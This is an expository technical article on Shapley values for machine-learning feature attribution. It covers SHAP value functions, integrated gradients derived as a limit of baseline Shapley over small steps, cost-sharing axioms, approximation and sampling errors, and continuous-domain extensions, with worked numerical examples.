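# Shapley Values for Continuous Features, and What Sampling Does to SHAP Scores

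## Shapley values, and what changes when the players are feature values

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among the players who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a contribution to cooperative game theory, and economists and political scientists have used it to divide surpluses and measure voting power. In machine learning, the payoff is a model's prediction and the players are its input features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debt. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known version of this approach, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For a given prediction, each feature gets a SHAP score, and the scores add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction.

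Many features are continuous, such as income, which can take any value in a range. A data set may contain a given exact income only once. Shapley devised his rule for players who either join a group or stay out of it, but income is never absent, because every applicant has one. SHAP scores therefore depend on a convention for what the model would predict without the income, and usually also on the sampling used to compute that prediction.

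### The division rule

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) starts from a finite set of players, $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$. Any subset $S$ is a coalition. A value function $v$ gives every coalition a number $v(S)$, the total payoff its members can obtain together. When player $i$ joins $S$, the payoff changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution to that coalition. This contribution usually depends on which players are already in $S$, so a fair division has to average it over many coalitions.

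In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. The large party creates a majority only when it joins two or three small parties. With one small party it has only 48 seats, and four small parties already have 52 without it. If the six parties join the coalition one at a time in random order, the large party comes third or fourth in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The small parties share the remaining 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each.

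The general rule works in the same way. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, arranged the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and wrote $P_i$ for the set of players who come before player $i$. The value to player $i$ is the expected marginal contribution on arrival:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\big[v(P_i\cup\{i\})-v(P_i)\big].$$

Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$, and collecting them gives a sum over coalitions. For a coalition $S$ without player $i$, there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange its members first and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange everyone who comes after $i$, out of $n!$ orders in all. Hence

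$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The two formulas always give the same number. The distinction matters in practice because an algorithm can sample orders or it can sample coalitions.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with the following four properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to $v(N)$, or to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ if the empty coalition has a payoff of its own. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. The dummy property gives zero to a player who never changes the payoff. Linearity means that if one game is a weighted sum of two others with the same players, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley's own list had three axioms, according to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, because his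 version of efficiency also covers dummies. It requires the members of a group $T$ to divide exactly $v(T)$ among themselves if players outside $T$ never affect any payoff.

Uniqueness follows from simple games in which a group $T$ earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them $1/|T|$. Every game in which the empty coalition earns nothing is a unique weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity fixes the shares in all of them.

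The case for the Shapley value as a fair division depends on its axioms. Serrano regards additivity, the plain-sum case of linearity, as a mathematical convenience with less normative content than the others. Serrano also reports a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young that derives the same formula without additivity or the dummy property. The theorem instead requires that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, and it keeps efficiency and symmetry.

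### What a model lacks

All of this assumes a value function. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, observe that machine-learning models "are not coalitional games by default". A model $f$ takes a list of $d$ numbers, while a game takes a subset of players, so we have to build a game from the model.

Each feature contributes one player, even if it can take infinitely many values. A model with ten continuous features therefore has ten players and $2^{10}=1{,}024$ coalitions, just like a model with ten yes-or-no features, and Shapley's formula applies to both unchanged. The feature values enter the formula only through $v$. Game theorists have extended the Shapley value to continuous quantities (the Aumann–Shapley value), but SHAP does not need that extension to be well defined.

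A model's inputs have no absent state. Chen and colleagues illustrate the original idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If one stays at home, the company still makes some profit, which an accountant could look up. In Shapley's 1967 paper, the players are a landlord and several peasants. Without one peasant, the others bring in a smaller harvest, and without the landlord there is no field and no harvest. The payoff of a partial coalition is a fact about the farm. A model with two inputs has no such payoff for one input alone, because $f(0.9,\ \cdot\ )$ with the second place left empty is not a number.

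Zero cannot stand for absence either, because it is a value like any other and often an arbitrary one. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They write the same model with men coded as 0 and then as 1, and replace absent features with zero. The same man gets a gender score of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second, although his prediction is the same. So the gap exists for yes-or-no features too, but it is harder to fill from data when features are continuous, because there may be no other rows with exactly the same known values.

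One could actually remove features by training a new model on every subset of them and comparing the models' predictions. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method for linear models, Shapley regression values, that does this. It takes $2^d$ training runs, and Chen and colleagues object that the result doesn't really explain the original model, since most of the predictions come from other models.

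### Three ways to fill the gap

SHAP keeps the one model and puts something in the empty places. Let $x$ be the explained point, the input whose prediction is to be divided, and write $x_S$ for its known features and $\bar S$ for the absent ones. Three value functions are in common use. Baseline Shapley takes the absent values from one fixed reference input $b$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal SHAP averages over the values that the absent features take in the data, without regard to the known ones:

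$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional SHAP averages over the same features, but only as they are distributed among cases that share the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

When every feature is known, all three give $f(x)$. When none is known, the two averages give the mean prediction and the baseline version gives $f(b)$. The marginal scores are the average of the baseline scores over all reference inputs in the data.

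Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and then simplified it in two steps. If the features are independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the average prediction equals the prediction at the average input, which is a fixed baseline. They made these assumptions to make the computation feasible, but the first became standard. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr* that the estimator Lundberg and Lee proposed computes the marginal version despite the definition, as does almost all later software. The exact marginal score is therefore the natural target for most computed SHAP scores.

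The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP can change an explanation substantially. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, and a model that predicts $y^2$ and ignores $x$. The data consist almost entirely of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal shares, with a tiny probability of (5, 5). The average prediction is about 2.5 and the prediction at (5, 5) is 25, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the features. Marginal SHAP gives all of it to $y$. Conditional SHAP gives about 11.25 to each feature, because $x=5$ implies $y=5$ in these data.

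The dummy property still holds in the conditional game, even though the model does not use $x$. In that game $x$ is not a dummy, because adding it to the empty coalition raises $v$ from about 2.5 to 25. Shapley's axioms hold for $v$, and a reader who wants them to hold for $f$ has to check that separately. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the problem to the distribution of the features, which has no counterpart in the original theory.

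The uniqueness theorem has the same limit. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation has three properties close to Shapley's: the scores and a constant term add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's score does not fall when its contributions rise. But they proved it for a given mapping from coalitions to model inputs, and that mapping is the choice in dispute. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) concludes that the axioms govern only how one combines the $2^d$ coalition values into $d$ scores. If the coalition values are badly chosen, no way of combining them will help. Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise write in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice, and that its marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

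Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Jullum and colleagues favour the conditional one, because the marginal average includes combinations of values that never occur, where the model's output has little practical meaning. Chen and colleagues accept marginal scores for describing how the model computes its output, and conditional scores for describing what information each feature carries about that output. The second view seems right to the extent that these are different questions. For example, someone debugging a model wants to know that it ignores $x$, and the conditional score of 11.25 would mislead them.

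### A worked example

A small model shows every step. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\cdot x_2$, let both features be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the explained point be (0.9, 0.8), where the prediction is 0.72. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions coincide. Each feature has an average of 0.5, and an absent feature contributes that average to the product:

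| Known features | Calculation | Value $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |

With two players there are two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, and $x_2$ then adds 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and $x_1$ then adds 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32. The scores are the averages:

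$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.20+0.32)=0.26,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.27+0.15)=0.21.$$

They add up to 0.47, which is the prediction of 0.72 minus the average prediction of 0.25, as efficiency requires.

The uniqueness argument gives the same result. On its own, $x_1$ raises the prediction by 0.20 and $x_2$ raises it by 0.15. Together they raise it by 0.47, which is 0.12 more than the sum. This surplus exists only when both features are known, so by symmetry each gets half of it, 0.06, on top of its separate effect. In a model that only added its features, there would be no surplus.

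The surplus also makes the score of one feature depend on the value of the other. For any explained point, the first score is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(x_1-0.5)(x_2+0.5).$$

With $x_1$ held at 0.9, the income score runs from 0.10 when $x_2=0$ to 0.30 when $x_2=1$. Two applicants with identical incomes can thus get different income scores from the same model, even when the scores are computed correctly.

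Replacing the average by a fixed baseline changes the numbers again, and sometimes their signs:

| Reference input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| (1, 1) | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.28 |

With reference (0, 0), the two features are equally important, because changing either one alone leaves the product at zero. With reference (1, 1), both lower the prediction. All three rows are exact Shapley values of a legitimate game, and each explains why the prediction differs from the one at its reference. The middle row equals the marginal scores only because the product is linear in each feature separately and the features are independent. For $x_1^2\cdot x_2$ they would differ, since the average of $x_1^2$ is 1/3 and the square of the average is 1/4.

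### Where a computed score can depart from the exact one

The first source of discrepancy is the choice of value function, and it differs in kind from the later ones. Someone who wants marginal scores but computes baseline scores at (0, 0) will get 0.36 for $x_1$ however long the computer runs, because 0.36 is the correct baseline score.

The next step is to average the model's output over the absent features. In the example, this took one multiplication per coalition because the distribution was known and the model was simple. In applications the distribution is unknown, so software averages over a finite set of data rows, called the background sample. The difference between this average and the one over the full distribution causes background error. Baseline Shapley avoids this step because it needs only one model evaluation per coalition, but it depends entirely on one reference input.

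Finally, the Shapley value sums over coalitions. Two features have four coalitions, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. A direct calculation evaluates the model for every combination of coalition and background row, so with ten features and 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction takes about 100,000 evaluations. Chen and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for every possible game is unlikely to exist. Most general-purpose methods therefore evaluate only some coalitions or orders, which introduces a coalition-sampling error. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions.

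Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score directly as $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, the feature's weight times its difference from the average, so there is no need to sum over coalitions. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) treats product games, of which $x_1\cdot x_2$ is about the simplest case, and computes their Shapley values to within any tolerance the user sets. This guarantee covers the numerical error for a game that is already specified, but explicitly excludes the statistical error from using a finite background average in place of the population average. A score can therefore be correct to many decimal places for the game defined by 100 rows of data and still differ noticeably from the score for the population they came from.

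## Extending the Shapley value from present-or-absent players to continuous amounts

With a fixed reference input, a feature that joins a coalition switches directly from its reference value to its actual value. An applicant's income, for example, might switch from 30,000 to 80,000, and the model's predictions for incomes in between do not affect the score. Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied ways of dividing a payoff that do take intermediate amounts into account. One of these entered machine learning in 2017 under the name integrated gradients.

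"Continuous" has two meanings in this literature, one of which is that there are infinitely many players. Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) studied games in which no individual player has any special significance, as models of mass phenomena in economics, and their 1974 book developed the theory. Neyman's *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (2001) describes a typical case, a corporation with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. Large groups of minor stockholders can influence a vote, though each one alone has practically no effect.

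In the other meaning, there are few players, but each contributes an amount. Suppose three departments share a computing centre and order different quantities of machine time. The joint cost depends on all three quantities and has to be divided among the departments. Friedman and Moulin (1995; journal version 1999) compared rules for such problems in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. The classic game is the special case in which every player demands either nothing or one unit, as Moulin and Vohra (2003) note in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*.

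Explaining a prediction from continuous features is a cost-sharing problem. Each feature is a player, its distance from the reference is the amount demanded, and the change in the prediction is the cost. There are infinitely many players only when the input is itself a curve or a field, such as a temperature profile.

### Cutting a feature into steps

One way to include intermediate amounts is to divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treat each step as a player. A feature's score is then the sum of the ordinary Shapley values of its steps. For the product $x_1\cdot x_2$, dividing the changes into steps doesn't alter the scores, for any reference and any $m$. It does alter them for $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ with reference (0, 0) and explained point (5, 1), an example Sundararajan and Najmi use to compare methods. The prediction in this example rises from 0 to 216.

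With $m=1$ we get baseline Shapley. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds $5^3=125$. If it comes second, it adds $216-1=215$. The scores are therefore 170 for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$.

With $m=2$, there are two steps of 2.5 for $x_1$ and two of 0.5 for $x_2$. The two steps of one feature are interchangeable, so the 24 orders of the four players reduce to six equally likely patterns:

| Order in which the features move | Total added by $x_1$ |
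|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 125.00 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 155.00 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 188.75 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 166.25 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 200.00 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 215.00 |

In the order 1, 2, 1, 2, for example, the first step of $x_1$ raises the prediction from 0 to $2.5^3=15.625$. A step of $x_2$ then raises it to $3^3=27$, and the second step of $x_1$ raises it to $5.5^3=166.375$. So $x_1$ adds 15.625 + 139.375 = 155. Its average over the six patterns is 175, which leaves 41 for $x_2$.

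With $m$ steps, this model's scores are exactly $180-10/m$ and $36+10/m$. Ten steps give 179 and 37, a hundred give 179.9 and 36.1, and the scores approach 180 and 36 as $m$ grows.

The limit has a simple formula. Let every step arrive at its own random time, uniform between 0 and 1, which puts the steps in random order. At time $t$, each step has arrived with probability $t$. If there are many steps, a share close to $t$ of every feature's steps has arrived. With 100 steps per feature, the share halfway through typically deviates from one half by about five percentage points, and the deviation shrinks as $m$ grows. The model's input at time $t$ is therefore close to $b+t(x-b)$, a point on the straight line from the reference $b$ to the explained point $x$. A step of feature $i$ that arrives then changes the prediction by about $(x_i-b_i)/m$ times the model's slope in that feature. Averaging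 over $t$ and adding the $m$ steps gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

This is the formula for integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for deep networks in 2017. In the example, both slopes at time $t$ are $3(6t)^2=108t^2$, which integrates to 36, so the scores are 5 × 36 = 180 and 1 × 36 = 36.

The argument holds for smooth models in general. Neyman gives the underlying theorem. If $f$ has continuous derivatives and every player is small enough, each player's Shapley value differs from the corresponding integral by an arbitrarily small fraction of the player's size. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same limit geometrically, using a box with the reference at one corner and the explained point at the opposite corner. Baseline Shapley averages over routes along the box's edges, while integrated gradients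 follows the diagonal between the two points.

The two methods can differ a good deal even for a simple model. For $x_1^2\cdot x_2$, explained at (0.9, 0.8) with reference (0, 0), baseline Shapley gives 0.324 to each feature, because the prediction stays at zero until both have moved. Integrated gradients gives 0.432 to $x_1$ and 0.216 to $x_2$, because it uses the slopes along the diagonal, which reflect the square on $x_1$. Baseline Shapley misses the effect of the square because it uses only the predictions at the corners of the box.

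### Which axioms select which method

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the four classic axioms when players are either present or absent, but according to Sundararajan and Najmi, infinitely many methods satisfy all four when players can participate in continuous amounts.

Each of the six patterns gives a division rule in which the features move in that order and each is credited with the changes it causes. Any weighted average of these rules satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy property, so those properties leave a choice of rule. Moulin and Vohra report the converse, which Wang proved in 1999: for demands in whole units and costs that never fall as demand rises, every additive method with non-negative shares and the dummy property is a weighted average of these path rules.

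Symmetry holds if every pattern has the same weight as its mirror image, in which the features swap places. With one step per feature there are only two patterns, 1, 2 and 2, 1, so symmetry fixes both weights at one half, which gives the Shapley value. With two steps there are three mirror pairs, and symmetry does not fix how much weight each pair gets. Putting all the weight on 1, 1, 2, 2 and its mirror image gives $x_1$ a score of 170, and putting it all on either of the other pairs gives 177.5. Splitting the weight between pairs can give any score in between.

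Sundararajan and Najmi take further axioms from cost-sharing theory to single out one method. Affine scale invariance requires that scores not depend on a feature's units or zero point. A temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, if we convert the reference too. Both baseline Shapley and integrated gradients satisfy this axiom. Demand monotonicity requires that if a model's output never falls when a particular feature rises, raising the feature's value at the explained point does not lower that feature's score. Proportionality requires that if a model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values.

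Given some technical conditions, baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the classic axioms plus scale invariance and demand monotonicity. In cost sharing, where the reference is zero, this method is called Shapley–Shubik. If we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, the only method that satisfies the axioms is integrated gradients, whose cost-sharing form is called Aumann–Shapley.

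Baseline Shapley violates proportionality on the cube. The model depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$, to which $x_1$ contributes five times as much as $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, a ratio of exactly 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

Integrated gradients in turn violates demand monotonicity. An example is the model $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with reference (0, 0). When the explained point is (5, 1), $x_2$ is the smaller number along the whole straight path from the reference, so the slope is 0 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$, and the scores are 0 and 1. If $x_1$ were 0.5 instead, it would be the smaller number and would get the whole prediction of 0.5. Raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 5 therefore lowers its score from 0.5 to 0, although the model's output never falls when $x_1$ rises. With baseline Shapley, the same change raises the score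 of $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.5.

At (5, 1), the baseline Shapley scores are 0.5 each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features have moved and then rises to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which do not follow from their definition. With a zero reference, no feature can lower the minimum by joining a coalition, so no score can be negative. Their numbers do follow from a different value function, which deletes the absent feature from the minimum instead of setting it to zero, so that $x_1$ alone is worth 5 and $x_2$ alone is worth 1.

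Friedman and Moulin proved that no rule that is additive in the cost function and satisfies the dummy property can satisfy both demand monotonicity and their version of proportionality, by which everyone pays the average cost per unit when the goods are interchangeable. Their third method, serial cost sharing, combines demand monotonicity with a cap on what anyone pays for interchangeable goods, but it fails scale invariance, which makes it a poor fit for a model with income in euros and age in years.

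The dummy property is open to dispute in cost sharing. Moulin and Vohra point out that post offices charge the same for rural and urban letters, although delivery costs differ. Charging equally for equal demands is a reasonable principle there, but it is incompatible with the dummy property. The principle is less appealing for explanations, because it would give a feature that the model ignores credit for the prediction.

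The choice between the remaining two methods depends on the features. If a model uses only total income, and salary and rental income are separate inputs, proportionality seems right because a euro of rent should count as much as a euro of salary. For different kinds of features, such as income and age, a reader will probably expect a higher income to get a higher score when the model's output rises with income, and only baseline Shapley guarantees this. For images, Sundararajan and Najmi add that with a black reference image, the diagonal passes through darker versions of the same picture, whereas baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones and produces less realistic inputs.

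These uniqueness results come from cost-sharing theory, which assumes a zero reference, non-negative amounts and a cost that never falls as demand rises. Few models meet these conditions, so Sundararajan and Najmi turn every explanation problem into the difference of two cost-sharing problems. Scale invariance lets them measure each feature as a distance from the reference. Linearity lets them add a linear function steep enough to remove any decrease, then subtract that function's scores afterwards.

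For example, explaining the product $x_1\cdot x_2$ at (0.9, 0.8) with reference (1, 1) gives distances $z_1=0.1$ and $z_2=0.2$. The model becomes $(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$, which falls as the distances grow. Adding $z_1+z_2$ turns it into $1+z_1z_2$, which does not fall. The baseline Shapley scores are 0.01 each for $1+z_1z_2$, and 0.1 and 0.2 for $z_1+z_2$. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives −0.09 and −0.19, which match the scores in the earlier table of reference inputs.

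### Error in the path integral

For most models nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software evaluates the slopes at a finite number of points on the path and averages them. This error has nothing to do with background data or sampled coalitions. Its size depends on the number of points and on where they lie. For the cube, ten points give the following results:

| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | True difference minus sum |
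|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of each interval | 179.55 | 35.91 | 215.46 | 0.54 |
| Right end of each interval | 207.90 | 41.58 | 249.48 | −33.48 |
| Exact integral | 180.00 | 36.00 | 216.00 | 0.00 |

The right-end rule overshoots because the slope increases along the path and the rule uses the largest slope in each interval. With 50 points it still gives 185.4 for $x_1$, whereas the midpoint rule gives 179.98. Doubling the number of points roughly halves the right-end rule's error and divides the midpoint rule's error by four.

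The last column is the efficiency gap. The exact scores must add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. Computing this difference takes only two model evaluations, so one can check every explanation without knowing the exact scores. A large gap means the path needs more points or a better rule.

A small gap is weaker evidence, because errors in different features can cancel. For $x_1^3-x_2^3$ with reference (0, 0) and explained point (1, 1), the exact scores are 1 and −1. The right-end rule with ten points gives 1.155 and −1.155, so both scores are off by 15.5% but the gap is zero. Doubling the number of points and comparing the individual scores would reveal this error. Neither check tests whether the reference or the path was a sensible choice. Sarpong and Commey list both among the choices that a study should report, since some variants of integrated gradients replace the straight line with other paths, such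 as one through progressively blurred images.

The method introduces integration error but works without using coalitions. One gradient calculation in a neural network yields the slopes for all features at once, so the number of path points does not have to grow with the number of features. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this approach to 1,671,587 players, each a user of the social network Bluesky. It divides several measures of attention to a topic among them, using formulas simple enough to handle a million users in under ten milliseconds. Earlier Shapley studies of such systems had included at most about a thousand players. For one technology topic, the 1% of users with the most followers got 3.7% of the total, and the 90% with the fewest got 76.4%.

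### Models without usable slopes

Decision trees and their ensembles predict the same value throughout a region and jump at its boundary, so their slope is zero inside every region and undefined at the jumps. For a model that predicts 1 if $x_1$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, with reference 0 and explained point 0.9, integrated gradients gives a score of 0. The prediction rises by 1, so the efficiency gap is 1, and adding path points does not close it. Baseline Shapley gives $x_1$ the correct score of 1 because it uses only predictions. For this reason, tree explanations use the Shapley value with one player per feature.

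The slope formula breaks down here, but the idea of small steps can still work. Consider a model that predicts 1 when $x_1+x_2$ is at least 3, with reference (0, 0) and explained point (5, 1). The small steps act as voters in a weighted voting game, where a coalition needs half of the total weight to win. Neyman reports that when every voter in such a game is small, a group's Shapley value approaches its share of the votes. The small-step scores therefore approach 5/6 for $x_1$ and 1/6 for $x_2$. Baseline Shapley gives 1 and 0, because $x_1$ reaches the threshold alone and $x_2$ cannot. The slope formula gives 0 for both.

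### Inputs that are curves or fields

A temperature profile along a rod has a value at every point, so any list of its features depends on the measurement grid. Halving the spacing doubles the number of players and changes every Shapley value. A better method would score regions of the rod in a way that doesn't depend on the grid.

Aumann and Shapley's theory treats every point as a player and every region as a coalition. A value assigns each region a score, and the scores of regions that do not overlap add up. A single point typically gets zero, so the scores can be read as a density. The axioms resemble those for finite games: linearity, symmetry, efficiency and positivity, which requires non-negative scores when enlarging a coalition never lowers its payoff. Neyman notes that no value exists on the space of all such games. However, exactly one exists on some large classes, including games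 whose payoff depends smoothly on finitely many measures of a coalition, such as its length or weight. For those games the value is again an integral along a diagonal.

Outside such classes, one can approach the value through finite games. Divide the players into blocks, treat each block as one player and compute ordinary Shapley values. Then divide the blocks further and repeat. If $\pi_k$ is the $k$-th division and $\psi v_{\pi_k}(T)$ is the total for the blocks inside region $T$, the asymptotic value is

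$$\varphi v(T)=\lim_{k\to\infty}\psi v_{\pi_k}(T).$$

It exists only if every admissible sequence of ever finer divisions leads to the same limit, for every region.

Delicado and Pachón-García (2025), in *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value*, apply this to models that predict a number from a curve. They score the model as a whole rather than a single prediction. The payoff of a set of intervals is the model's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the test outcomes that its predictions account for) when the model is given the true curve only on those intervals. They fill in the rest of the curve with its expected values given the known part, so the payoff is conditional. They also show that the diagonal integral is unavailable because, even for a linear model, the payoff depends on infinitely many measures, which change with the coalition.

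In the simulations, they cut each curve into 20 intervals and averaged over 1,000 random orders. They combined three types of curve, two sample sizes, two noise levels and four rules for the outcome into 48 scenarios. They repeated each scenario 100 times and computed scores for three kinds of model. When the outcome was a weighted average of the curve, the scores peaked where the weights did. In one scenario with a non-linear outcome, the linear model had a mean $R^2$ of 0.03 and got scores of zero everywhere, while a neural network with an $R^2$ of 0.34 got high scores in the right region. Scores that describe the model should behave this way, so a flat result can come from a poor model as well as from an irrelevant curve.

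They also explained models that predict the fat content of meat from the infrared spectra of 215 samples. With 20 intervals of 10 nanometres and 5,000 orders, all three models had their highest score between 1,040 and 1,050 nanometres and their lowest between 970 and 980. This agreement is encouraging because the models are very different. But neither the simulations nor the meat study used more than 20 intervals, so they do not show how close the scores are to the asymptotic value. Finer divisions would take longer to compute. In one simulation with 20 intervals, a single explanation took 25 seconds with 1,000 orders and 109 seconds with 5,000.

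Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) do vary the grid in *OperatorSHAP*, which explains neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations and accept an input field on any grid. For a smooth operator, they define a game in which a region's payoff is the change in the prediction at one chosen point when the input in that region switches from a reference field to the actual one. They prove that this game has a unique Aumann–Shapley value, which takes the form of integrated gradients for fields. They then train a second network to predict the density of this value directly. In each training step, they draw a random coalition, add up the predicted density over its region and compare the total with the coalition's actual payoff. The convergence theorem applies to one fixed game divided ever more finely, but training uses a slightly different game for each grid, so the theory supports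 the training procedure but doesn't fully cover it.

They tested it on ten data sets from physical equations and two on irregular meshes. The reference was a Shapley estimate that used 300,000 model evaluations for most data sets. These are the median correlations with that reference for two equations, one for a simple flow in one dimension (Burgers) and one for waves in shallow water:

| Equation | Grid points | OperatorSHAP | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
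|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 64 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Burgers | 256 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.946 |
| Burgers | 1,024 | 0.900 | 0.958 | 0.050 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.996 | 0.729 | 0.970 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.964 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.136 |

KernelSHAP used 1,024 evaluations on the two coarser grids and 2,048 on the finest, far too few for 1,024 players. Integrated gradients, with 50 path points, did better than OperatorSHAP on Burgers and worse on shallow water. The reference is itself an estimate, so its noise may explain some of the decline on the finest grid.

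Stiller and colleagues also tested a yes-or-no output, which was 1 if the prediction was closer to its value for the actual field than to its value for the reference field, and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients then gave zero everywhere, but OperatorSHAP still reached correlations of 0.990 on Burgers with 64 points and 0.831 with 1,024.

Training the second network takes a lot of compute, and it saves compute overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaces. Where slopes are available, integrated gradients performs about as well on most of the equations. Stiller and colleagues attribute this to the games being close to additive. Integrated gradients is therefore the more sensible choice for anyone who needs a few hundred explanations of a smooth model.

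## Averaging over an absent feature when no two data points share a value

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients need only one reference input. Conditional SHAP needs the average prediction among cases that share the known values, which it must estimate from a finite table. For a categorical feature such as marital status, this can be done by averaging the predictions for all the married applicants in the table. With a continuous feature, usually only one row matches. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that looks for clients with a credit score of 3.879 and an income of $112,643. The only match is likely to be the client whose prediction the bank wants to explain.

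In the running example, the value of 0.45 for $x_1$ alone came from the known distribution. A table of 1,000 or even a million random rows would almost certainly contain no second row with exactly 0.9 in the first column.

### Why all features get the same score

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the calculation as deleting rows from a table of data. It starts with all the rows and adds the features in random order, each time deleting the rows that differ from the explained point in the new feature. A coalition's value is the average prediction over the remaining rows, and each feature is credited with the change in that average when it is added.

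Suppose the explained point is in the table and none of its values occurs in any other row. The first feature to arrive, whichever it is, deletes every row except the explained point. The average jumps from the table's mean prediction $\bar f$ to $f(x)$, and the later features have nothing left to delete. Each of the $n$ features comes first in a share $1/n$ of the orders, so every feature gets

$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\bar f}{n}.$$

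This formula uses only one prediction and one mean from the model. In the running example, if we take the table's mean as 0.25, both features get (0.72 − 0.25)/2 = 0.235 instead of 0.26 and 0.21. That error is small enough to go unnoticed, but the error is much larger at the point (0.9, 0.3). The exact scores there are 0.16 and −0.14, because a high $x_1$ raises the prediction and a low $x_2$ reduces it, while the formula gives 0.01 to each. If we add a column of random numbers that the model ignores, all three features get 0.157 at the original point (0.9, 0.8), including the random one.

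Collecting more rows doesn't help, because the point being explained still matches only itself. If that point is not in the table, no row matches and the average is undefined.

### Unused features and combined models

The earlier example with the model $y^2$ is a case of this formula. The table below adds a second model, $x$, and the sum of the two.

| Share of the data | $x$ | $y$ | $y^2$ | $x$ as a model | $y^2+x$ |
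|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| about ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| about ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

At (5, 5) both values are unique, so for $y^2$ each feature gets 11.25, half of the 22.5 to be divided. The two features depend on each other in this distribution, but in a finite table the same result appears if $x$ is pure noise and happens to have a unique value in that row. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone which of these situations produced them.

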